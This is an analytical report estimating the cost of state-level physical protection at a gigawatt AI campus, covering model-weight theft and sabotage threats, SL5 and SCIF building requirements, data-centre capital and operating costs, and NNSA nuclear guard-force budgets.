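# What State-Level Physical Protection Would Cost at an AI Campus, Estimated from Nuclear Guard Forces, Classified Buildings and Secure Embassies

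## What has to be paid for

An AI campus is a group of data centres on one site where companies train and run artificial intelligence models on specialised processors called accelerators. The most valuable thing inside is a file containing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to create it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

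Ordinary data centres already have fences, cameras, locks and some guards. State-level physical protection goes further, with guards, barriers, buildings and access rules meant to withstand a foreign state's priority operation. Nobody seems to have published a budget for it at an AI campus, so an estimate has to draw on what governments spend to protect other places, such as nuclear weapons sites, buildings for classified work and embassies. The estimate also requires a list of what to buy, which depends on what the foreign state is trying to do.

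### Theft, sabotage and armed attack

A spy service that wants a copy of the weights will try to leave no trace. RAND counted 38 ways of stealing weights, and many exploit the building or the people in it, such as planting a small device, slipping past entry controls, tapping a line, reading the faint electronic emissions of working equipment, or bribing or extorting an employee. Some are cheap; one of RAND's examples is a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. An armed guard at the gate adds little protection against covert theft, so the money goes into sealed rooms, shielding, and the vetting and supervision of staff.

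Weights are at least bulky, running to terabytes. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that algorithmic secrets (the methods that make training cheaper or better) can fit in a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise those and walk out, so offices need protection as well as computer halls.

A saboteur aims to make a training run fail or go wrong unnoticed, or to stop the power and cooling. Thiergart argues that the motive for sabotage grows as AI companies hand more of their research to their models, because if progress compounds, even a rival that has caught up and has little left to steal gains by setting the other side back. How much it would gain is guesswork, and Thiergart allows that recovery might take days, weeks or months. The effect on the budget is clearer. A thief of model weights has no interest in a substation or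 a row of chillers, but a saboteur may prefer to attack them, so the area worth protecting grows from the computer halls to the whole site.

RAND's list of physical attacks ends with armed break-in and military takeover. To defend against these, a campus has to pay for armed guards, vehicle barriers, and enough delay between the fence and the servers for the guards to arrive. These do little against air attacks, which have already hit data centres. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, records drone strikes in March 2026 that hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike that damaged a third in Bahrain. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, citing Reuters, describes a Ukrainian drone strike on 8 October that started a fire and suspended operations at a Russian data centre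 in Sasovo, where Yandex kept two AI supercomputers.

Russia's digital ministry has responded with guidance for operators, according to *Для российских ЦОДов определили правила защиты от беспилотников*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру based on reporting by the newspaper Kommersant. The ministry recommends underground, rock or bunker sites for the most important data centres, and a mix of physical reinforcement and electronic jamming more widely. Market participants expect shelters, nets, sensors and backup systems to add 5 to 10% to costs. But all these strikes came amid armed conflict. At a campus in the United States, the government would presumably be mainly responsible for air defence, and the owner would pay to stop people on the ground.

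### Security Level 5 and its adversary

RAND also supplied the scale that people in this field now use, which runs from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5). Each level corresponds to the class of operation it should defeat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 adversary as the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they have a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades.

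The $1 billion describes the size of the attack, and a defender does not have to match it. If anything, the figure understates the attack, since RAND notes that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for. RAND's levels also rest heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Their views were fairly close on digital intrusion and weaker attackers, but varied widely on emissions, physical access and the most capable states, which are what a physical budget has to cover.

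RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect integrity and availability, so their version of SL5 covers sabotage too. They wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

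### What the draft requires of a building

For buildings, the task force borrows from American intelligence practice. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building accredited for the most sensitive US intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705, sets the rules for building and accrediting one. TEMPEST is a set of US standards for stopping electronic emissions from revealing information, often by shielding. Thiergart and colleagues apply a subset of ICD 705 to Red Zones, their term for hardened enclosures that must contain every system with network access to protected information. The table lists their main requirements. The last column, which shows what would drive the cost of each, is an inference and does not come from the draft.

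| Requirement | Specification in the draft | What the cost would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 enclosure | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling; sound insulation; no windows unless safety codes require them; protection at every pipe and cable opening | Floor and wall area, number of openings |
| Emission shielding | Radio-frequency shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated power conditioning, no wireless devices | Surface area, electrical load |
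| Shielded racks | 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, for systems that process the protected models | Number of racks |
| Interlocking entry doors | A vestibule at every entry and exit, with multi-factor authentication and sensors against tailgating | Number of entrances |
| Intrusion alarms | Sensors at all perimeter entry points and motion detection inside; response in 5 minutes for open storage, 15 for closed | Number of zones, guards within reach |
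| Two-person rule | Two authorised people present at all times; continuous escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance | Hours of work inside |

Some of these requirements are severe. Attenuation of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, and a rack that gives off a lot of heat is hard to seal inside a metal box. The cost of the two-person rule recurs with every repair, though it looks minor beside the construction work, and escorts for outside technicians could be expensive.

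Alarm response times affect whether a campus needs its own guards. In closed storage, staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers when they leave. They can't do that with a running cluster, so the five-minute response time for open storage probably applies to a computer hall. Meeting it on a large or remote campus nearly requires an on-site response force. Police1 notes that the officers who answer a call at a data centre ordinarily come from the local department and may not know what the building is for.

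But Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how large a guard force should be or whether guards should carry weapons. Their list of attack routes includes physical intrusion but does not mention armed assault separately. Estimating the cost of guards therefore requires another model, and the protective forces at US nuclear sites are the obvious choice.

The document is also a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It binds no company, and it concentrates on measures with long lead times. The authors leave several physical questions open:

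- how strictly to classify Red Zones for emissions, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share
- whether the systems that hold weights need their own rack, their own room or their own building
- whether an owner who certifies its own facility gets real assurance, compared with government accreditation

The answers to the first three could move the construction cost a good deal.

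### How much of a campus is a Red Zone

In an office, "every system with network access to protected information" might mean a few rooms, but a training cluster works as one machine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes fast links that join the accelerators within a rack and another high-speed network that joins the racks, to form "a unified AI supercomputing system". While a large model is being trained, its weights are spread across many of those processors, so nearly every rack has a network path to them.

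*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that the usual remedy of dividing the network and inspecting what crosses the divisions is less useful inside a training cluster, because the traffic there is extremely heavy. On a literal reading, then, the Red Zone includes all the computer halls that a training cluster occupies. Shielded racks could be needed throughout the same halls, because Thiergart and colleagues require them in Weight Enclaves, the inner networks for systems with direct access to the weights, and place training there.

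Remote offices count as well. If researchers in San Francisco connect to the protected network, their workspace has to meet the same building rules.

A company could shrink the protected area. The rules apply only to models that the company has designated as needing SL5, and to related secrets, and a campus may devote only part of its capacity to them. Generators and chillers could perhaps stay outside if their control systems have no path to the protected network. Work that serves customers over the internet could not run on that network anyway, because the network has no outside connections. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a company could keep serving its models at all under SL5.

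RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with few features for inference (running models that have already been trained), and says they can be built today with proven technologies. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them less useful, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The report does not settle how much of a training campus an owner could leave unhardened, so an estimate has to cover both a small enclave and a whole set of computer halls.

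### The commercial starting point

*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the security industry's trade body, gives an older rule of thumb that physical security takes about 1 to 1.5% of the total cost of building a data centre, or $10 million to $15 million per $1 billion of construction. Dunton adds that many data centres now spend 5% or less, and that major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1%. These figures are usable as an order of magnitude, but the paper provides no dataset for them, and a trade body whose members sell security equipment has an interest in finding budgets too low.

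The percentage is a share of a build budget. Dunton's breakdown of such a budget covers land, the building shell, electrical systems, cooling, fire suppression and fitting out, but not servers. It also excludes guards' wages in later years. Operators are trying to reduce that wage bill, and Dunton reports a push to replace fixed guard posts with sensors, cameras and remote monitoring, but protection against an armed team would increase it.

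The trade body, the Security Industry Association (2026), now wants formal risk assessments rather than habit to guide spending. It also wants security staff involved before anyone buys land or signs a lease, partly because a badly chosen site can require "cost prohibitive compensating measures". *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, judges that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state threats, and it also argues that building security in early is simpler and more cost-effective. If both are right, the cost of protection depends partly on how early the owner plans for it.

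The US government has not yet issued guidance for the building. The analysis by Guo and Tomlinson is the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which took comments on it from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment, and its use by private companies is voluntary. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that older data-centre standards also rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. For now, the SL5 draft is the better list of what to buy, although it has gaps.

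### Turning a benchmark into an estimate

With no price list for a protected AI campus, each item has to borrow its price from somewhere else. The arithmetic is short:

$$\text{added cost} = \text{unit cost at the benchmark} \times \text{quantity at the campus}$$

Multiplying the known cost per mile of a secured fence at a nuclear site by the miles of fence at the campus gives an estimate of the campus's fence cost. Most errors in such estimates can be caught by checking that the benchmark has the same function, unit and cost base as the item being estimated.

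Function is the hardest condition to satisfy. People talk and read in a SCIF, so part of its price is for sound insulation, which matters less in a hall full of fans. An AI campus also needs hundreds of megawatts of power, and the cooling to match, brought through a sealed and shielded wall, and the price of a SCIF includes little of that work. Nuclear guards protect material that could kill many people if stolen. Embassies have to survive crowds and vehicle bombs, often in the middle of a city. Each of these resembles an AI campus in some respects, and a careful estimate includes only the costs that would also apply to the campus.

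Mismatched units cause less obvious errors. Builders usually price offices by floor area and data centres by electrical capacity, so applying a SCIF price to a campus requires knowing how much floor area each megawatt needs. Quadrupling a site's land only doubles its fence if the shape stays the same, while quadrupling the hardened floor area takes about four times the floor and ceiling work. Adding megawatts on the same plot may add no fence. Dividing a nuclear site's whole security budget by its acreage would therefore mislead. An owner also pays for a wall once but for a guard every year, so the wall's cost has to be spread over its life before the two can be added.

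The cost base matters whenever a source gives a percentage. In an invented example, ordinary office space costs $400 a square foot, and secure construction adds $100, or 25%. A computer hall costs $2,000 a square foot because of its power and cooling plant. If the same walls still add about $100, the premium there is 5%. Applying the 25% to the computer hall would give $500, five times too much. Counting the servers in the base would shrink the percentage further without changing the dollar cost. The Russian figure of 5 to 10% cannot be turned into dollars for a campus in the United States, because Клерк.ру applies it to the cost of facilities and of providers' services together and does not specify whether the servers count.

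## What a gigawatt AI campus costs to build and run

The reference campus has 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity for computing equipment, and sites of that size already exist. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, reports that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs Anthropic's models, draws 1,037 megawatts.

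That gigawatt is IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, which gives the total facility power. Some cost estimates use IT power and others use facility power, which makes the same campus look cheaper per gigawatt.

### Epoch's model of the annual cost

Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a typical 1-gigawatt site in the United States, owned and run by a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft). The modelled site takes all its power from the grid, and all its servers are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system with 72 accelerators. The estimate includes land, construction, substations, servers, networking, outside fibre, electricity, water, maintenance, wages and taxes. The total is $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the campus. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt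 site with older servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

These inputs do not list security separately. A commercial site's security spending is either included in the construction and wage figures or left out.

The electricity bill is easy to reproduce. Epoch assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that the whole site uses 1.14 times as much energy as the equipment, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

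$$1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 0.71 \times 1.14 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590\ \text{million a year}$$

Buildings and servers take another step, because the owner pays for them at the start and uses them for years. Epoch multiplies most capital costs by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the cost charged to each year. For an asset that lasts *n* years, with a cost of capital *r*, the standard formula is:

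$$\text{capital recovery factor} = \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

The factor covers depreciation and the return investors expect. Epoch's values are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, so $100 of servers costs $24 a year and $100 of building costs $13 a year. Those factors would fit a cost of capital of about 9%, with servers lasting five and a half years and the building fourteen, but that combination is an inference, and others fit nearly as well.

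Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the capital cost of individual data centres using a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the facility, land and utility works. The table applies the recovery factors to these totals.

| Item | Capital cost | Factor | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | 0.24 | $6.2 billion |
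| Facility, land and utility works | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, wages, taxes and water (remainder) | – | – | $0.1 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | – | $8.5 billion |

The parts add up to close to the published total. The facility line is slightly too high because Epoch charges land only for the capital tied up in it, since land does not wear out. The remainder is probably too low, but rounding in the two factors could easily account for another $0.2 billion.

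Servers and networking make up nearly three-quarters of the annual cost, so the total depends heavily on how long they last. Epoch calculates that the campus would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the average life of an accelerator at around seven years but notes that some people believe it could be as short as three. A security bill of $100 million a year would be a small share of the annual cost in either case, at 0.8% if the equipment lasted three years and 1.4% if it lasted seven.

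### Why estimates per gigawatt differ so much

Van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which compares data centres on the ground with data centres in orbit, gives a cost of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, drawing on data from Epoch and Nvidia. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports similar estimates of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.

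Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was looking ahead to later generations of accelerators, which will cost more per rack and per gigawatt. Epoch's model uses the GB200 systems that Bernstein also priced, so the reference campus belongs towards the lower end. Filling the same building with newer chips would raise the cost of the campus, so the same guards and walls would be a smaller percentage of it.

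Cost estimates also differ because they define a gigawatt differently. Bernstein puts the cost of a rack at $5.9 million, so $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, with roughly 170 kilowatts of the gigawatt for each. Van Berkel says a modern rack consumes 120 kilowatts, which suggests that Bernstein's gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch reports the same effect, with $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power typically becoming $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

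Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used a third measure, giving a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of *server* power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch's later figure of $38 billion is 14% lower almost entirely because it is per gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch now takes to be 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion.

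Kohli and colleagues give the lowest estimate, $21 million to $31 million per megawatt with servers included, or $21 billion to $31 billion per gigawatt. They do not specify whether they mean megawatts of total facility power. If they do, the top of their range agrees with Epoch's estimate, but the bottom is hard to reconcile with current prices for Nvidia systems.

Van Berkel's totals are more useful than his breakdown. His components add up to between $39.5 billion and $63 billion, a little more than the range he gives. Computing hardware and networking make up only about a third of his total, compared with about two-thirds of Epoch's. Epoch's split agrees better with the other evidence. Bernstein assigns $3.4 million of each $5.9 million rack to computing hardware, or 58%, and Kohli and colleagues put physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50% of capital cost. Van Berkel may have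 counted the accelerators without the rest of the server, since Bernstein's figure for accelerators alone is 39% of spending, close to van Berkel's 35 to 40% for "compute hardware".

Hardening a building does not usually change the price of the processors inside it, so a construction premium applies to only part of the $12 billion.

### Checking the facility cost

Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, publishes the main index of data centre construction costs. The 2025 edition, *Data centre construction cost trends*, lists US prices for air-cooled cloud buildings from $9.50 per watt in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $13.30 in Silicon Valley. AI servers need liquid-cooled halls, which cost 7 to 10% more. A dollar per watt is $1 billion per gigawatt, so the range for the reference campus is about $10.2 billion to $14.6 billion per gigawatt.

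Epoch's $12 billion unsurprisingly falls well within this range, because Epoch took its construction cost from Turner & Townsend's index. Epoch averaged the major US markets by capacity and added the premium for liquid cooling. Its total also includes land and utility works, which Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* excludes, along with site works, professional fees and active IT equipment.

Better evidence comes from KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026), which draws on the accounting firm's interviews with experts. In European markets, KPMG found construction costs of $6.7 million to $8.5 million per megawatt, plus $3.5 million to $3.8 million for equipment that the owner buys and the contractor installs, for a total of $10.2 million to $12.3 million. KPMG priced ordinary cloud buildings and left out substations and the fitting-out of computer halls,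 so an AI facility should cost somewhat more. Kohli and colleagues give $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell of an AI data centre, by which they seem to mean everything except the servers. None of these figures closely matches the reference campus, but all are compatible with $12 billion.

Prices have risen since. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*, relaying a CNBC report on the new edition of the index, gives $15.01 per watt in Silicon Valley and $10.51 in Dallas. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026) puts the North American average at $12.06 and the AI premium in the United States at around 10%. With that premium, the facility would cost about $13.3 billion at the average price and $11.6 billion at the Dallas one. Texas has more of the large sites that Epoch covers than any other state, so $12 billion is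 still a fair figure, though perhaps a little low for a project starting now.

The index may also be a poor guide to the cost of a gigawatt campus, because it describes a building of 30 to 50 megawatts in 2025 and 60 megawatts in 2026. Turner & Townsend expected in 2025 that very large campuses would be cheaper per watt. According to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, the 2026 edition is more cautious, because shortages of labour and equipment, complex designs and tight schedules can cancel the usual savings. If the construction cost is overstated, security will look like a smaller share of it than it really is, but an error of 10 or 20% in the facility cost would not change the overall conclusion.

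Turner & Townsend also break down the construction cost, and the breakdown matters more for security than the exact total. In a liquid-cooled data centre, electrical work and equipment account for 48% of the cost, mechanical work (mostly cooling) for 33%, the contractor's overheads and fees for 10%, and the shell and architectural work for only 9%. With a $12 billion construction cost, that 9% is about $1.1 billion for the walls, roofs, floors and doors of the whole campus.

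If hardening raised the cost of all that work by half, the extra $540 million would be 4.5% of the facility cost and 1.4% of the total capital cost. The true figure could be higher, because every pipe and cable entering a sealed hall also needs treatment, and some of that expense would fall under mechanical and electrical work. Even so, a very large premium on the walls would add little to the cost of the campus.

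### Comparing one-off and yearly costs

A hypothetical security package might include $1 billion of secure construction, paid once, and $100 million a year for guards. The construction would be 2.6% of the $38 billion capital cost, and the guards would be 1.2% of the $8.5 billion annual cost. Comparing the construction with annual spending (12%) or the guards with the capital cost (0.3%) would be meaningless, because each comparison mixes a one-time cost with a yearly one.

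Epoch's factor for the facility turns the construction into a yearly cost:

$$\$1\ \text{billion} \times 0.13 = \$130\ \text{million a year}$$

With the guards, the package then costs $230 million a year, or 2.7% of the annual cost.

The construction alone is 2.6% of capital cost but only 1.5% of annual cost. The annual share is lower partly because a wall outlasts several generations of servers, so its cost is spread over more years than that of most other capital. The annual total also includes electricity and wages. A reader who sees only one of these percentages needs to know which it is.

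Some security hardware has a shorter life than a wall. If the owner has to replace shielded racks whenever the servers change, the factor for servers applies, and $1 billion of racks costs $240 million a year. A shielded room that can house several generations of equipment would be much cheaper over time, even at the same purchase price.

### Buildings, fences and people

Epoch estimates the power, computing capacity and capital cost of each site it covers. Estimates of the reference campus's buildings, fence and staff rest on less direct evidence and are much less certain than the estimate of its capital cost.

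The reference campus would have roughly eight to ten buildings if each were the same size as those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Abilene has 824 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get total facility power. Epoch's best estimate of total power at Abilene is 147 megawatts per building, which implies seven or eight buildings in operation there. Each hardened building needs its own entrances and alarms.

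The best available comparison for floor area is Digital Realty's campus in west Charlotte, which Turner & Townsend describes as three million square feet for 400 megawatts. That is 7,500 square feet per megawatt, or 7.5 million square feet for a gigawatt. AI buildings should need less because liquid cooling fits more computing into each square foot. Five million square feet is a reasonable working figure for all the buildings on the reference campus, with 7.5 million as a high case.

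The computer halls could be far smaller than that. Van Berkel's gigawatt campus has 8,000 racks. Assuming 50 square feet per rack, which includes a share of the aisles and is meant to leave some room for network and cooling equipment, the halls would cover only 400,000 square feet. Real halls are unlikely to be packed so tightly across a whole site. But 5 million square feet is more than twelve times that area, a much wider gap than the disagreement about capital cost. Any estimate that prices hardening by the square foot therefore depends heavily on whether the secure boundary follows the halls or the outer walls of the buildings.

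The length of the fence depends on the size and shape of the site. A square site of 1,000 acres has a perimeter of 5 miles, and one of 400 acres, the size of a data-centre park that the developer Tract is planning north of Charlotte, has a perimeter of 3.2 miles. A long, thin site would need more fence for the same area. Five million square feet of single-storey buildings would cover only about 115 acres, so the most expensive fence need not follow the property line. An owner could put an ordinary fence around the land and a secured one around the buildings and the plant they depend on. Five miles of fence is a cautious working figure for the reference campus.

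The size of the permanent staff affects the cost of vetting and of the two-person rule. KPMG's national averages for labour at a 30-megawatt site run from $2.5 million to $4.5 million a year, which scales to $83 million to $150 million for a gigawatt. But one of KPMG's interviewees said that the same staff can run anything from 30 to 80 megawatts. If each crew ran 80 megawatts, labour for the campus would cost only $31 million to $56 million a year. At an assumed $150,000 per employee, including benefits and overheads, the full range of $31 million to $150 million would pay for about 200 to 1,000 people. Five hundred is a sensible middle value, excluding any extra guards or escorts and the researchers, who may work in another city.

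KPMG also found that the cost of commercial security depends on the number of guard posts and does not rise in proportion to megawatts. Most of its national averages for a 30-megawatt site fall between $0.6 million and $1.3 million a year. Scaling these up to a gigawatt gives $20 million to $43 million, but the actual cost should be lower because buildings on one campus can share gatehouses, patrols and a control room. Even $43 million is only half a per cent of the reference campus's annual cost.

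## What armed guards and secured perimeters cost

The best public price for a guard force that trains to meet an armed attack comes from the US nuclear weapons programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains nuclear warheads. Its Defense Nuclear Security programme pays for guards, security systems and vetting at the weapons laboratories, the production plants and the Nevada National Security Site. According to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains its annual budget request, the programme employs more than 2,200 armed, uniformed protective force officers, who secure more than 6,000 buildings and protect more than 60,000 people.

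These officers prepare for threats ranging from minor incidents to terrorism, so their budget is a fair guide to the cost of stopping a small armed team, but not a foreign army.

### The budget line by line

The table shows the whole programme in millions of dollars. US fiscal years begin on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 started in October 2026.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Share of 2027 request |
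|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 | 53% |
| Physical security systems | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 | 19% |
| Security planning and operations | 106.2 | 123.4 | 155.0 | 12% |
| Personnel security (vetting and badges) | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 6% |
| Nuclear material accounting | 53.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 5% |
| Information security | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 5% |
| Construction of a new perimeter at Y-12 | 54.0 | – | – | – |
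| Total | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 | 100% |

Congress has not enacted the 2027 figures. Military Times' *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown* (2026) reports that lawmakers had finished none of the 12 annual spending bills by September, and that the House voted 370 to 48 for a stopgap lasting until 11 December. NPR's *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms* (2026) says the stopgap holds spending at current levels, with a few exceptions. For now, guard funding presumably remains close to its 2026 level.

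The final figure could fall below the request. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that a House committee's bill gives the weapons account as a whole $22.07 billion, 20% less than NNSA requested but 8% more than it received in 2026. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that a later Senate draft would give NNSA more than the House bill. The price of a guard would change little either way, because the 2027 request for protective forces is only 3.5% above the 2026 budget.

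Spending on protective forces rose much more a year earlier, by 22% between 2025 and 2026, so an estimate based on the 2025 budget would already be well out of date. The Department of Energy expects spending to reach $770 million by 2031. It attributes the latest increase partly to new work, such as making plutonium cores for warheads at Los Alamos and Savannah River, and partly to higher wages for guards and other contractor staff.

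The programme doesn't cover computer security or the convoys that carry warheads between sites, which NNSA funds through separate budget lines. The 2027 request for information technology and cybersecurity is $935 million.

### From a budget line to the cost of a guard post

Dividing the guard budget by the number of officers gives a cost for each:

$$\frac{\$689.1\ \text{million}}{2{,}200\ \text{officers}} \approx \$313{,}000\ \text{per officer a year}$$

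The 2026 budget gives a cost of $303,000 per officer. Both figures are close to upper limits, because the force has more than 2,200 officers. But the budget line excludes what other agencies and companies pay for security at these sites, which could raise the cost. The Department expects to collect $52.6 million from them in 2027. If all of it went to guards, which is unlikely, the cost per officer would be $337,000.

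Much of the $313,000 goes on things other than an officer's pay, including specialised training, performance tests, buildings, equipment, firearms, ammunition and vehicles. The 2027 request also includes better shooting ranges. A campus that wanted guards of the same standard would need most of these too, though it might rent time on somebody else's range.

The same budget funds a second force that provides a check on the $313,000 estimate. NNSA's transport office has 506 federal employees, including pilots, office staff and the armed agents who escort nuclear weapons by road. Their salaries and benefits come to $109.2 million in the 2027 request, or $216,000 each. Adding medical checks, training, support contracts and similar costs, but not travel, brings that to $268,000. The comparison is imperfect because the agents work on the road rather than guarding a site, and because trucks, aircraft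 and other equipment are budgeted separately. Still, the $313,000 estimate looks about right, since it includes weapons, vehicles and buildings.

The more useful unit for planning is the continuous post, one guard position staffed at every hour of the year. A full-time officer nominally works 2,080 of the year's 8,760 hours, and perhaps 1,750 after holidays, sickness and training, so each post takes about five officers. A post therefore costs about $1.57 million a year at the 2027 request and $1.51 million at the 2026 budget. Since the per-officer figures are on the high side, $1.5 million is a reasonable round number.

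At $1.5 million a year per guard post, an owner has a strong reason to design the site to need fewer posts. With the capital recovery factor of 0.13 that Epoch AI uses for buildings, that annual sum would pay for about $11.5 million of construction. A turnstile, a second sensor or a better camera that makes one post unnecessary is therefore worth buying if it costs less than $11.5 million and is cheap to maintain. Commercial operators want to replace fixed posts with remote monitoring for the same reason.

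A private owner could probably pay somewhat less. The Department's transport office expects its wage bill to fall in 2027 because it is replacing experienced staff with junior ones, and a company in a cheap labour market could do the same. It could also accept less training. But ordinary contract guards provide a different service, so their lower price is not evidence that nuclear guards cost too much.

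### What the other half of the programme buys

Guards account for just over half of the Defense Nuclear Security request. The other budget lines have close equivalents at an AI campus, except for nuclear material accounting, which measures and tracks plutonium and uranium. Without that line, the others add about 80 cents to every dollar that NNSA spends on guards. The table converts these costs into units that could apply elsewhere.

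| Budget line | What it pays for | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security systems | Intrusion sensors, access control, barriers, explosive-detection dogs, counter-drone equipment | $251.4 million ÷ $689.1 million for guards | 36 cents per dollar of guards |
| Personnel security | Clearance decisions, badges, visitor controls, continuing checks on people in sensitive jobs | $83.0 million ÷ 60,000 people | $1,400 per person a year |
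| Information security | Searches for listening devices, control of classified documents and objects | $62.3 million ÷ 60,000 people | $1,000 per person a year |
| Planning and operations | Risk assessments, site security plans, performance tests, incident reporting | $155.0 million ÷ $1,085.8 million for the other relevant lines | 14% on top |

The vetting cost in the third column looks surprisingly low, given how much of the threat from a foreign intelligence service comes through staff. At $1,400 a head, vetting the reference campus's 500 permanent employees would cost $700,000 a year, less than half the cost of one guard post. This may be partly because the background investigations are paid for from another budget, since the Department of Energy describes the line as administrative support for clearances at each site. Even at ten times the price, vetting would cost $7 million a year.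 Access to records is a harder problem for a private owner than cost, because government investigators can consult records that a company cannot.

Searches for listening devices matter for the same reason. They address covert theft, but the budget line that includes them is less than a tenth of the guard budget, and the request cuts that line by 22% from 2026. The programme is built around nuclear material, so its spending is concentrated on armed threats. An AI company worried mainly about spies would spend a larger share of the same total on countering them.

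These ratios are averages over very different sites, and the wrong denominator can make an estimate badly misleading. The number of guard posts is a better basis than the number of buildings, because it depends directly on a site's gates, entrances and response teams. The whole programme costs $218,000 a year for each of its 6,000 buildings. At that rate, security for a ten-building AI campus would cost $2.2 million a year, which would pay for one and a half guard posts. Most of the 6,000 buildings are presumably offices, workshops and stores that need no guards of their own, whereas every computer hall in a large training cluster may hold part of the model.

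Part of the sum for security systems also goes to replacing barriers, cameras, lighting and sensors that have outlived their design lives, and to moving NNSA's most sensitive sites from Argus, an ageing alarm and access system, to a new one called Caerus. A new campus would start with modern equipment, so after a larger initial purchase, its yearly spending on systems should be lower at first.

### Sites with and without weapons-usable material

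The 2027 request averages $163 million for each of NNSA's eight main sites, which have about 275 officers each on average. Only five of the sites hold enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to require the strictest class of protection: Los Alamos, Pantex, Y-12, Savannah River and the Nevada site. Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have given up their large stocks, and the Kansas City plant makes non-nuclear parts.

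Livermore is the most interesting of these for an AI campus. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons and runs large classified supercomputers, so it mainly has to protect information and the people who know it. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* puts its share of Defense Nuclear Security funding at $91.7 million in 2025, $100.6 million in 2026 and $103.0 million in the 2027 request. The 2027 figure is 3.2% of the laboratory's $3.2 billion total budget.

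Livermore expects to collect another $12.5 million for security from outside customers, which would bring the total to $115.5 million. But the figure may also include the cost of managing the Argus system for the other sites, which isn't part of protecting Livermore itself. About $100 million a year is a fair estimate for the security of a large site that holds many secrets but no large store of weapons-usable material.

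If Livermore spends the same share on guards as the programme does, its guards cost $54 million, enough for about 175 officers to staff 35 posts around the clock. The true number could easily be 50 officers higher or lower, but this estimate suggests that an AI campus would need somewhere in the low hundreds.

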